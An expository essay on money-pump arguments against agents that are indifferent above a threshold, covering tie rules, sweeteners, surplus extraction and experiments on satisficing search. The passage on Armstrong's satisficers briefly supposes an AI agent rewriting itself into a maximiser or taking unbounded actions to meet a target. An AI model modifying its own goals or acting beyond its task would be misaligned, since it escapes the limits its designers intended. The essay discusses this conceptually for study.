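# Extracting Surplus from Agents That Are Indifferent Above a Threshold

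## What a threshold agent is and how a money pump works

A threshold agent is a decision-maker that wants more of something, on average, up to a fixed level, and is indifferent among all options at or above that level. Such agents are one way to make the idea of having enough precise. If the level is 10 and the agent holds 100, the worry is that someone could take the other 90, since the agent ranks 100 no higher than 10. It is also unclear whether this would cheat the agent or only take something it had no use for.

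Decision theorists' standard tool for such questions is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves a person paying for something they could have kept for free. It was first developed for people with cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A threshold agent's preferences are not cyclic, so we need to check how much of it applies.

### Lotteries, preferences and the threshold

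A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value, E(L), is the average of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities. A fair coin toss that pays 100 on heads and 8 on tails (written 100/8) has an expected value of 54. A sure 100 is also a lottery, with a single outcome.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) defines preference, indifference and preferential gaps using one relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent strictly prefers X to Y if this relation holds from X to Y but not from Y to X. It is indifferent if each is at least as preferred as the other. If neither is at least as preferred as the other, the agent has a preferential gap, which means it does not rank the two. An agent might take either option whether it is indifferent or has a gap, so Gustafsson distinguishes the two cases by making one option slightly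 worse. An indifferent agent should then prefer the other option, whereas an agent with a gap should still have no ranking. For example, someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange still cannot do so when the apple costs a penny.

A threshold agent with threshold t ranks lotteries by

V(L) = min(E(L), t).

The underlying value is the quantity inside the expectation, such as money. The agent's surplus is the amount by which the expected value of its holding exceeds t. With t = 10, the results for five lotteries are as follows.

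| Lottery | E(L) | V(L) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 16/0 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 20/0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100/8 | 54 | 10 | 44 |
| sure 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Below the threshold the agent maximises expected value, so it would give up a sure 4 for the coin toss 16/0. The last three lotteries tie, including 20/0, which pays nothing half the time but still ranks level with a sure 100. This seems odd for an agent that is supposed to be content with 10, but it follows from a formula that averages the outcomes before applying the cap. A capped-outcome agent instead maximises E(min(v, t)), capping each outcome at 10 before averaging. It scores 20/0 at 5 and 100/8 at 9, so it prefers a sure 10 to either.

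A threshold agent is easy to confuse with an agent that maximises a capped utility function. Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent with a target of 9 paperclips that is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 90% of ten is nine. A commenter rewrote this as min(E[paperclips], 9) and pointed out that the agent would be just as content with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of ten but will almost certainly produce none. An agent that maximised E[min(paperclips, 9)] would reject that gamble and make nine paperclips instead. Armstrong's agent is a threshold agent, and so is the agent with a threshold of 10 used here.

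### Satisficing, and which kind this is

Settling for enough is usually called "satisficing", an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices perform the calculations economic theory requires, and proposed simpler procedures they might use. One example is a house seller who considers any price of at least $15,000 good enough and anything lower unsatisfactory. The seller's pay-off is 1 or 0, so $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000, and the answers to it distinguish three things that "satisficing" now means.

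Satisficing can mean stopping a search early. A house seller, for example, may receive offers one at a time, have to accept or reject each before seeing the next, and take the first satisfactory one. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, gives the similar case of a shopper who stops at the first wine good enough for dinner. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, say the concept has two elements, search and an aspiration level, which is the minimum the person will accept. But a seller who stops at $16,000 need not be indifferent between that and $25,000, because the two offers were never available at the same time.

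Satisficing can also mean refusing anything below a target. In an appendix, Simon describes a seller who sets an acceptance price each day and takes the highest offer above it. This seller still prefers more money to less, so nobody could buy the house for $16,000 while another buyer was offering $25,000. Simon also derives, as a maximiser would, the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the expected sale price if the seller waits and continues to choose well.

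Finally, the 1-or-0 pay-off can be read literally, so that the seller does not care whether the price is $16,000 or $25,000. Simon's chess player comes close to this, since a player who has found one forced mate generally does not worry about whether another move also forces mate. Only a satisficer in this sense, indifferent above a target, has a surplus that it does not mind losing, and this is the only sense at issue here.

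The threshold agent differs from Simon's seller, however, because it prefers 8 to 4, whereas the seller's pay-off is flat below the threshold as well as above it. Simon's rule for choosing under uncertainty also requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, regardless of its probability, so with the threshold at 10 it would reject 100/8 because of the 8. And Simon expects people to raise their aspiration level when they find satisfactory options easily, whereas t stays fixed however rich the agent becomes.

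Byron discusses the philosopher Michael Slote's view that it can be rational to choose an option one judges inferior, provided it is good enough. For example, someone who prefers Zinfandel to Shiraz and has a bottle of each might open the Shiraz, declining to act on that preference. A threshold agent is different because it doesn't prefer 100 to 10 at all, so I expect different answers when we ask whether each has lost anything.

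### The dean and the three contracts

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) presented the classic money pump and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the extra prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between them is large enough to outweigh the prestige.

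The candidate starts with A. The dean hints that C might be available, and the candidate pays the dean $20 to get it. Then the dean mentions B, which is more prestigious for only slightly less money, and the candidate pays another $20 to switch. Then the dean mentions A, and the candidate pays a third $20. The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start the cycle again by offering C.

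Each step of the pump requires the candidate to strictly prefer one contract to another. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some small amount to get it. If the candidate had been indifferent between two of the contracts, the dean might still have arranged a swap, but could not have counted on a fee for it.

A candidate who knows the dean's whole plan in advance can do better. At the last step the candidate would pay to go from B back to A, so accepting B at the second step means ending up with A minus the fees. The candidate prefers C to that, so takes C and stops. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version, and reorders the offers. The dean now begins by asking for a small fee to go away and leave the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if the candidate refuses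 that too, C for A. Working backwards, the candidate would take C at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between B and A minus a small fee. The candidate prefers A to B by more than the fee, so foresight leads them to pay it.

In this literature, a souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, contract A minus $60 is a souring of contract A. A sweetening is a version that is certainly better in one such respect and otherwise the same. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step, as in the reordered version of the dean's scheme. It is non-forcing if going along is never irrational but is optional in at least one step.

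The person with the apple and the orange shows why this matters. Someone offers the orange for the apple, and then offers the apple back for the orange plus a penny. With a gap at each step, neither swap seems irrational, and together they cost a penny for an apple the person already had. But the person may also stop at the orange, and then the trader has merely exchanged one fruit for another. Gustafsson thinks non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes for this reason. (Gustafsson goes on to argue that a careful person would refuse the first swap, and then constructs a longer pump that catches careful people too.)

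### Why the dean's scheme fails against a threshold agent

The threshold agent assigns a single number, V(L), to every lottery L with a finite expected value. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the agent's ranking of these lotteries is complete, though it has ties. The ranking is also transitive, because if V(X) is at least V(Y), and V(Y) is at least V(Z), then V(X) is at least V(Z). The agent therefore cannot have the dean's cycle of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because that would require V(A) > V(B) > V(C) > V(A), and no number is larger than itself.

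The definition implies a slightly stronger result, that any swap the agent makes out of strict preference raises the expected value of what it holds. Suppose the agent swaps X for Y because it strictly prefers Y, so V(Y) > V(X). Since V never exceeds 10, V(X) must be below 10, and therefore E(X) = V(X). E(Y) is at least V(Y), so E(Y) > E(X). For example, the agent might pay 3 to exchange a sure 4 for a sure 8, which leaves it with 5. If a swap lowers the agent's expected value, the agent must have been indifferent between the two options.

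In the discussion of transitivity in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson warns that indifference that survives a souring (a slight worsening of one option) is open to the same kind of pump as a preferential gap. The example is a traveller who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston for $1, but who prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. The threshold agent is also indifferent between 100 and 50 and between 100 and 49, but because it is indifferent between 50 and 49 as well, it lacks the strict preference that makes the traveller's attitudes intransitive and that the pump needs.

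It is not clear that 49 is a souring of 50 for this agent. A souring has to be worse in a respect the agent cares about, and this agent cares about money only while its expected holding is below 10. If 49 does count as a souring, the agent violates what Gustafsson calls the Souring Principle, that one always prefers an option to its souring. If it does not, a loss above the threshold is not the kind of loss that money-pump arguments are about. Much of the disagreement over whether anyone can exploit a threshold agent is about whether such a loss counts as a souring.

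Davidson and colleagues' story about the department head fits a threshold agent less well than their remark about someone who finds each item in a long row equal in value to the next, yet thinks the first better than the last. They say such a person will exchange the first for the last "in a series of equal swaps", which is inconsistent with thinking the first one better. A threshold agent could go from 100 to 90, from 90 to 80 and so on down to 10 in the same way, leaving someone else 90 richer. But it does not think 100 better than 10, so the swaps are consistent with its ranking.

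The first question in a case like this is whether the agent will trade at all. The ranking permits a swap of 100 for 10 but does not require it, so the answer depends on how the agent chooses between tied options, or on whether the other party can add something that breaks the tie. If the agent will trade, the next question is how much anyone can take from it, and whether they can leave it with less than 10. Chance may change the answer, because an agent that holds 100/8 before the toss may hold only 8 after it, and because the ranking violates independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. Once the size of the loss is clear, the remaining question is whether it counts as a loss for an agent that was indifferent to it all along.

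## Checking whether a sweetener can make the agent trade

A trader who wants the agent's surplus would rather not depend on how the agent settles ties. The usual solution is to add something small to the option the trader wants the agent to take, so that the agent is no longer indifferent and has to accept. Stuart Armstrong's post *Money pumping* (2009) separates ordinary money pumps, in which the victim may be indifferent to some of the trades, from strict ones, in which every trade is to the victim's advantage. Armstrong says the difference rarely matters, because the trader can add "a tiny trinket" to each indifferent trade and get the trinkets back later. Armstrong allows for exceptions in "odd preference systems" without describing any, and the threshold agent has such a system.

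### How a small bonus turns ties into a pump

Gustafsson illustrates the method with coffee. Someone who cares only about taste cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. These preferences contain no cycle, so the dean's scheme does not work on them as they stand. Small charges can produce a cycle, however. Suppose the drinker would pay up to 20 cents to have three lumps instead of one. Then:

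- The drinker prefers three lumps at 10 cents to one lump for free.
- Two free lumps tie with three free lumps, so a charge on the three should tip the balance towards the two. If the drinker prefers two free lumps by some margin, they also prefer two lumps at 5 cents to three lumps at 10 cents.
- One free lump ties with two free lumps, so the drinker prefers one free lump to two lumps at 5 cents.

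The drinker now prefers one free lump to two lumps at 5 cents, two lumps at 5 cents to three lumps at 10 cents, and three lumps at 10 cents to one free lump, so the dean can exploit this cycle. Charging for one option has the same effect here as adding a bonus to the other.

Gustafsson objected to this method in 2010 and repeats the objection in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The second and third steps assume that if X ties with Y, and Y is better than a soured Y, then X is also better than the soured Y. That is a special case of transitivity, and transitivity is what the pump was supposed to defend. The traveller choosing between Austin and Boston rejects exactly this assumption. (Gustafsson's alternative in 2010 used lotteries and a dominance principle, though Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, argues that it covers fewer cases than Gustafsson intended.)

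### Why no bonus is large enough

The threshold agent's ranking is transitive, so Gustafsson's objection is no help to it. The small-bonus approach fails for a different reason. Suppose the agent holds 100 and the trader offers it another 100 with a bonus of 1. The agent compares

min(101, 10) = 10 with min(100, 10) = 10

and is still indifferent. A bonus of a million would make no difference either. V never exceeds 10, so once the expected value of the agent's holding is 10 or more, it cannot strictly prefer any offer of money to what it already has. The trader would happily spend 1 to gain 90, but can only pay in a currency the agent has stopped wanting.

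Below the threshold, a bonus can make the agent trade. The agent is indifferent between a sure 8 and 16/0, but if the trader adds 20 cents to the top prize, the expected value rises to 8.10 and the agent must take the gamble. At exactly 10, the agent responds to losses but not to gains. It is indifferent between a sure 10 and 20/0. It stays indifferent if the trader raises the top prize to 21, but refuses the gamble if the trader lowers it to 19.

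The online post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* describes an agent for which payments fail for a different reason. Its cyclic preferences are so slight that even the smallest possible payment outweighs them, so a trader could lead it round the cycle for ever without collecting anything. Gustafsson suggests charging indivisible payments with some small probability, but according to the post, probabilities cannot be made arbitrarily small in practice either. With the threshold agent, the problem is that no payment is large enough to make it trade, and offering the payment as a gamble does not help because the result is still capped at 10.

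### An unbroken tie is not always a gap

Gustafsson's test for telling indifference from a preferential gap also works with a bonus instead of a charge. Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) states the underlying rule that an agent indifferent between two options will start to prefer one if either is sweetened or soured at all. For example, an agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh bill.

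By that rule the threshold agent has a gap between two pots of 100, because adding a bill to one pot doesn't make the agent prefer it. But the agent ranks each pot at least as high as the other, so it is indifferent. The test fails here because it works only if the agent wants the extra bill, and the threshold agent does not prefer 101 to 100. The person who cannot compare an apple with an orange does prefer a free apple to one that costs a penny, and is only unsure how either compares with the orange. Anyone using this test should therefore first check that the agent prefers the improved option to the original, because otherwise an unbroken tie is no evidence of a gap.

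Inferring from an unbroken tie that the options are unranked is known as the small improvement argument. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that it cannot distinguish real incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than". In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) treat it as one of three related arguments and derive the rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal an incomplete ranking. The threshold agent's ties involve neither vagueness nor incompleteness, because V gives every option an exact number.

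### The Precaution Money Pump

If the threshold agent did have gaps, it would have to worry about Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, which is meant to force a loss on anyone with a gap. In terms of the apple and the orange, a person holds the apple and knows that a trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the person accepts one:

1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Pay two pennies and keep the apple.
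3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay a penny.

Anyone who refuses all four offers keeps the apple for free. Gustafsson works backwards from the last offer, where the person has a preferential gap between the apple and the orange minus a penny and so might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave them with the orange minus a penny, which is worse than the orange, or with the apple, which they don't prefer to the orange, so a careful person takes the orange at the third offer.

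The second offer is a choice between the apple minus two pennies and the orange. That is another gap, so the person might pay the two pennies. Refusing the first offer is therefore risky, because the person could end up paying two pennies instead of one, and the only other result is the orange, which they do not prefer to the apple minus a penny. So the careful person pays a penny for an apple they could have kept for nothing.

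Thornley argues that the person doesn't need to be this careful, because they could adopt a policy of never choosing anything they consider worse than an option they have already turned down. Someone who had refused the orange would then not accept the orange minus a penny, so refusing the orange would carry no risk. Thornley shows that the policy never requires acting against a strict preference, provided that the person's strict preferences are transitive and that they can foresee the offers and their own later choices. Gustafsson thinks that only the options still available should matter at each choice, so the refused orange should not affect how the person responds to the fourth offer. Whether the pump works on gaps depends largely on which of them is right.

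The threshold agent does not need to take a side. The version of the pump that Gustafsson aims at the traveller, with ties in place of the gaps, requires the agent to prefer A to a soured A while being indifferent between B and each of them. For an agent that ranks by V, this means

V(A) > V(soured A), V(B) = V(A) and V(B) = V(soured A),

which is impossible, because the two equalities make V(A) and V(soured A) the same number. The same holds for any agent whose ranking is transitive. Things that tie with B also tie with each other, so a group of tied options can never contain both an option and a worse version of it.

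Mongin notes that psychologists often explain intransitive ties by thresholds of perception, as with the coffee drinker. With that kind of threshold, a person can't tell each option in a chain from the next but can tell the first from the last. The threshold agent's cap instead makes it indifferent among all lotteries with an expected value of 10 or more.

Suppose a trader runs the pump on this agent. Let A be a sure 100 and B be the coin toss 150/50. The trader offers to take 1, to take 2, to swap 100 for 150/50, and to swap 100 for 149/49. Everything the agent could end up holding has a V of 10. Refusing an offer can't lead to anything the agent considers worse, so it has no reason for caution at any stage. It might still hand over 1 at the start, because it is indifferent, but nothing requires it to. The trader could try a charge large enough for the agent to care about. If the agent held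 10.50, paying 1 would leave it with 9.50, which it considers worse. But it also considers 9.50 worse than 150/50, so the tie that the pump relies on is gone.

### A sweetener in a second good

The trader can do better by offering something other than money. Suppose the agent compares options by min(E, 10) and breaks ties by choosing the one with more trinkets. It has 100 in money and no trinkets, and the trader offers it 10 and one trinket for the 100. Both options score 10, so the trinket breaks the tie. The agent therefore strictly prefers the offer and must accept it, giving up all 90 above the threshold for one trinket.

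The trader could not have taken any more. The agent would refuse 9.99 and a million trinkets, because that offer is worse on money and the agent considers trinkets only when the money comparison is tied. The most it will pay for a trinket is therefore its surplus, which is 90 when it holds 100, 5 when it holds 15 and nothing when it holds 10.

Some researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains software agents by rewarding them, deliberately design agents with this kind of ranking. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a method in which the user lists objectives in order of importance and sets a threshold for each except the last. The agent counts expected return on each of those objectives only up to its threshold, and considers the next objective only to break ties on the earlier ones. If money is the first objective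 and trinkets are the last, the result is the agent just described.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) presents a similar rule as a filter. The agent discards every action that falls below the first threshold and chooses among the rest by the next objective. If no action reaches the threshold, it keeps whichever comes closest. If it were offered 100 with no trinkets, 10 with one trinket or 9 with fifty, it would discard the 9 and then choose the 10. The paper calls the version with thresholds more controversial than the version without them, because the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary. That choice also determines how much a trader can take from the agent.

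If the agent ranked money first without a threshold, it would not give up a penny of its 100 for any number of trinkets. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) studies objectives of this kind, in which the smallest gain in the first priority outweighs a large gain in the second, as might suit a critical safety requirement. With the threshold, the agent would give up any amount of its money above 10 for a single trinket.

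Two other designs protect the agent less well. One adds the goods together with weights, for example by scoring an option at min(E, 10) plus 0.1 for each trinket. The agent would then accept falling slightly below its threshold for one trinket, and would give up almost everything for a hundred. The other replaces the fixed threshold with a margin. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller might ask to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, rather than within 30 minutes. An agent that accepts up to 20% less money than the best option available would trade its 100 for 80 and a trinket. If it recalculates the margin at each offer, it would then accept 64 and another trinket, and after eleven such trades it would have less than 9.

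| How the agent ranks money and trinkets | Least money it must accept in place of 100, if one trinket comes with it |
|---|---|
| min(E, 10) only | nothing compels it to trade |
| money without limit, then trinkets | 100 |
| min(E, 10), then trinkets | 10 |
| min(E, 10) plus 0.1 per trinket | just over 9.90 |
| money within 20% of the best option, then trinkets | 80, and less with each further trade |

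The second good can be intangible. If the agent would rather be left in peace, other things being equal, a trader can pester it and charge 90 to stop. So to find out whether anyone can compel an agent to trade, we have to look beyond its attitude to money, because any other preference, however slight, could cost it the whole surplus.

### Pump or purchase

Selling 90 for a trinket is not a money pump, though it looks like a terrible deal. The main premise of money-pump arguments, which Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, is that a rational person does not knowingly end up with a souring of something they prefer and could have kept by refusing every offer. The agent prefers 10 and a trinket to 100, and the combination is not a souring of 100 because it includes something extra that the agent wants.

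In *Money pumping*, a pump must also bring the victim back to where they started, so the trader would have to recover the trinket, as Armstrong suggests. Suppose the trader offers the agent 50 for it. Selling would raise the agent's money from 10 to 60, which makes no difference to its ranking, and leave it without a trinket, which it considers worse. It would refuse this or any other sum. It would sell the trinket for money only if its expected holding of money fell below 10, and then it would accept a penny. A longer series of trades wouldn't help the trader either. The agent ranks holdings by one number and uses a second to break ties. This ranking is transitive, so trades the agent strictly prefers can never lead back to the original holding or to anything worse.

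The trade is therefore a purchase, and whether the price was bad by the agent's own standards depends on what else it could have bought. Suppose a shop sells trinkets for 1 each. The agent could spend 90 there and keep 10, ending up with ninety trinkets instead of one, which it prefers. If it knows about the shop and thinks ahead, it will reject any offer from the trader of fewer than ninety trinkets. A rival trader would also force the first to offer more. One trinket buys the whole surplus only if the agent has no better use for the money or fails to foresee one. If it fails to foresee the shop, it loses 89 trinkets that it wanted because of poor foresight, not because of its preferences.

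In the comments on *Money pumping*, Armstrong discusses someone who dislikes uncertainty and pays to be rid of it. The trader is either pumping this person or selling them a service, depending on how one models the case. Armstrong thinks that most people would call it a service at the time but feel afterwards that they had been pumped, especially if the trader kept doing it. With no shop or rival trader, the agent never comes to feel pumped, because it still prefers 10 and a trinket to the 100 it gave up. This does not settle whether the trader has exploited it. The trader also cannot repeat the trade, because an agent with 10 has no surplus left and would not pay even a penny for a second trinket.

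## Working out what the agent does when options are tied

A trader who has only money to offer cannot break the tie between 100 and 10. Whether the agent swaps then depends on its tie rule, which is how it chooses between options it is indifferent between. The formula min(E, 10) doesn't include one. In *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, van Rooij (2011) represents a satisficer as a function that takes a set of options and returns the good ones, possibly several. Given 100 and 10, the threshold agent's function returns both. But the agent can hold only one of them, and the trader's profit depends on which one it picks.

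### Armstrong's argument that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined

Stuart Armstrong thinks this gap is a problem for satisficers in general. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong recalls arguing that the usual definition leaves too much open because it allows many pathological behaviours. Armstrong's example is an agent whose target is an expected utility of 0.5, which it can reach by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent might press the button and do nothing else, but it might also write a giant piece of Harry Potter fan fiction first, or turn itself into a maximiser, which would press the button too. All of these reach the target, so the agent's goal doesn't rule any of them out. Armstrong says that designers who want the agent to do only the minimum have to build that in deliberately.

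One reply was that the agent would not do these other things unless it gained utility from them. But when two plans tie, the agent has no reason either way about writing the story. The reply works for an agent that also cares about its time, because saving time then breaks the tie, just as a trinket does.

Another reply is that maximisers face ties too. It appears in the comments on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, where someone answers that exactly balanced options are much rarer for a maximiser. An agent that maximises expected money also loses nothing on average however it settles a tie, because when it holds 100 it is indifferent only to offers with an expected value of exactly 100. The threshold agent is indifferent between 100 and everything from 10 upwards, so it can lose up to 90 when it settles a tie.

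A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* says that a satisficer is well specified once it has a way of scoring solutions, a threshold, and an order in which it considers them. It stops at the first solution that reaches the threshold, so anyone who knows all three can work out which solution it will pick, or the probabilities if the order is partly random. The commenter calls a satisficer "well-behaved" if it considers solutions roughly in order of effort and side effects. To adjust the light in a room, such an agent would consider moving the curtains early on and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. It would almost certainly stop before it considered destroying the sun.

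Armstrong's main point still holds under this answer, since the threshold alone does not determine what the agent does. But the answer also shows that a rule for breaking ties is easy to add, and some researchers add one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a satisficer as an agent that picks uniformly at random among the lotteries whose expected utility reaches the threshold. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 and the threshold is 3, the agent picks the 10 or the 5 with equal probability.

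### How much each rule loses

Suppose the agent holds a sure 100 and cares only about money, and the trader can repeat an offer as often as they like.

If the agent keeps what it has whenever options tie, it refuses every such offer and loses nothing. It also refuses to swap its 100 for 200, which isn't a missed opportunity by its own ranking.

If the agent always accepts a tied offer, the trader offers 10 for the 100 and gains 90 in one swap. The trader could also ask for 1 at a time, which would take ninety swaps.

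If the agent tosses a fair coin, each offer succeeds with probability 1/2. The average number of offers the trader has to make before the agent accepts one is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2.

A trader who asks for all 90 at once therefore needs 2 offers on average. A trader who asks for 1 at a time needs 90 acceptances, which take 180 offers on average. The standard deviation is √180, or about 13, so the number of offers will usually fall between 150 and 210. With unlimited time, both traders get 90. With only ten offers, asking for 90 each time brings in 89.91 on average, because the agent refuses all ten offers only once in 1,024 cases, while asking for 1 each time brings in an average of 5.

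An agent that takes the first satisfactory option it sees loses 90 if the trader shows it the 10 before it considers its own 100, and loses nothing if it considers the 100 first.

| Tie rule | Loss from 100 | Offers needed, asking for 90 at once | Offers needed, asking for 1 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep what it has | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| always accept | 90 | 1 | 90 |
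| toss a fair coin | 90 | 2 on average | 180 on average |
| take the first satisfactory option | 90 if the trader's option comes first, otherwise 0 | 1 | 90 |

Under all of these rules, the agent stops losing once it holds 10. When it holds 11 and the trader asks for 1, the agent compares min(11, 10) with min(10, 10). These are equal, so it follows the tie rule. When it holds 10 and the trader asks for 1, the agent compares min(10, 10) with min(9, 10). The first is larger, so it strictly prefers to refuse and the tie rule doesn't apply.

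The same reasoning covers any series of swaps between sure amounts. The agent gives up X for Y only if V(Y) is at least V(X). If X is 10 or more, V(X) is 10, so V(Y) must also be 10, and Y must be at least 10. No tie rule and no number of offers can therefore cost the agent more than its original surplus. Below the threshold, two sure amounts tie only if they are equal, so the tie rule costs nothing there. (Chance complicates this, because a lottery with an expected value of 10 can pay less than 10.)

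A trader may leave some of the surplus behind by asking for amounts that don't divide it evenly. If every request is for 7, an agent that accepts whenever it is indifferent will go from 100 to 16 in twelve swaps, then refuse the thirteenth, which would leave it with 9.

### What the trader can arrange

Keeping its current holding in a tie protects the agent completely in ordinary trades, but only because doing nothing leaves it with its 100. Suppose the trader can arrange for the 100 to turn into 10 on Friday unless the agent objects. An agent whose rule is to preserve its current holding in a tie will object and keep the 100, while one whose rule is to take no action in a tie will let the deadline pass and lose 90. The two rules give the same result whenever a trade needs the agent's consent, so someone could easily build one while intending the other.

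The effect of taking the first satisfactory option depends just as much on the set-up. If the agent always considers its own holding first, the rule amounts to keeping what it has. If the trader writes the list, the agent accepts whatever satisfactory option the trader puts at the top.

An agent that picks at random among all satisfactory options has a different weakness, which is that the trader can increase its average loss by adding options. If the trader offers one contract that would leave the agent with 10, the agent keeps its 100 half the time and loses 45 on average. If the trader offers nine such contracts, which can be identical except for their serial numbers, the agent keeps its 100 only one time in ten and loses 81 on average. With ninety-nine contracts, the average loss is 89.10.

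A trader who doesn't know the threshold can find it by making requests, because the trader loses nothing when the agent refuses. Suppose the agent has 100, its threshold is 10, and it always accepts in a tie. The trader knows that it accepts ties, but knows only that the threshold is a whole number no greater than 100. The trader starts by asking for about half of what the agent has left each time. The agent gives up 50, then 25, then 13, and has 12. It refuses to give up 6, which would leave it with 6, and then refuses to give up 3, which would leave it with 9. The trader now knows that the threshold is 10, 11 or 12, and asks for 1 twice. The agent accepts both times, so the trader has found the threshold and taken all 90 in seven requests.

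If the agent takes the first satisfactory option, the trader can show it 1, then 2, then 3 and so on. The agent passes over nine options and stops at 10, the lowest amount it would accept. A refusal is harder to interpret when the agent tosses a coin, because an indifferent agent would also refuse half the time. The trader can check by repeating the offer, since an indifferent agent would refuse ten times in a row only once in 1,024 cases.

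Keeping the threshold secret is more useful against someone who can make only one offer. Suppose this trader thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and faces an agent that always accepts in a tie. A request for an amount a succeeds if the threshold is no higher than 100 − a, which has a probability of (100 − a)/100. The trader's average gain is therefore

a × (100 − a)/100,

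which is largest when a is 50, where it equals 25. The agent with a threshold of 10 would accept that request and keep 50, whereas a trader who knew its threshold would have left it with 10.

### How order affects people's choices

Herbert Simon noticed that the order of options matters to satisficers. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes him as saying that people often examine alternatives one after another, and that we may not know what determines the order. Simon also expected people's aspiration levels to change in ways that make the satisfactory solution nearly unique, which would leave few ties to settle. The threshold agent's target is fixed, so its ties would not be reduced in this way.

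Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, studied how people search through a list. They asked students at New York University to choose among 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions to make the task difficult. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the largest amount almost 38% of the time, and the amounts they chose were on average $3.12 per round, or 17%, below the maximum. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time and the average shortfall was $7.12.

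To learn how students reached their final choices, Caplin and colleagues ran a second version with 76 students and 1,066 sets of options. Students could change their selection at any time during two minutes, and their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment. They learned which moment only afterwards, so they had a reason to select the best amount they had found so far. Their successive selections therefore recorded their search.

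The record fitted Simon's account fairly well. For 68 of the 76 students, selections rose in value often enough to suggest that they were working out one amount at a time. Students also tended to stop once they had found an amount above a certain level. For the simpler sums, the estimated level was $9.54 with ten options and $15.54 with forty. For the harder sums, it was $6.36 and $10.84. A fixed stopping level for each kind of set correctly described whether students stopped or went on in about 86% of cases with simple sums and 78% with hard ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. A model in which students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes fitted the data worse.

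About 53% of the students searched the screen from top to bottom, and they were less likely to find the best amount when it was further down. A trader who controlled the screen could therefore have saved money by putting an adequate amount near the top. In another experiment, 21 students saw lists that mixed simple and complicated sums, and they tended to look at the simple ones first. The trader could also use this tendency by making the best option hard to read.

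But these students, like the house seller who takes the first satisfactory offer, were not threshold agents. They switched to larger amounts when they found them, and probably stopped because more arithmetic was tiresome. The study is good evidence that the order of options can determine what a satisficer ends up with, but it doesn't show that people will give up a surplus they already hold.

Caplin and colleagues also point out that the satisficing model makes testable predictions about final choices only if the order of search never changes. An observer who doesn't know the order can explain a great many choices as satisficing, which is an empirical counterpart to Armstrong's complaint. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, suggests looking at search directly. A satisficer should choose the last option it looked at, unless it has looked at them all, and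 should be less likely to keep searching after seeing something better.

Other researchers have found a similar mixture of careful choice and dependence on order. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had seen, and their rule for stopping combined features of satisficing and optimal search. But they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. *A Satisficing Choice Model* similarly models consumers whose choices depend on the order in which they evaluate products. It includes an experiment that recorded both search and choice, because the model requires data on both.

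### What satisficing algorithms do above their target

Computer scientists have had to choose tie rules for satisficing programs, mostly for what they call bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms", each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, score a learner by how far its chosen arms fall short of a satisfaction level S. An arm with average reward μ adds

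max(S − μ, 0)

to the learner's "satisficing regret" each time the learner picks it. This is the same as S − min(μ, S), so a learner that minimises it ranks arms exactly as a threshold agent with threshold S would.

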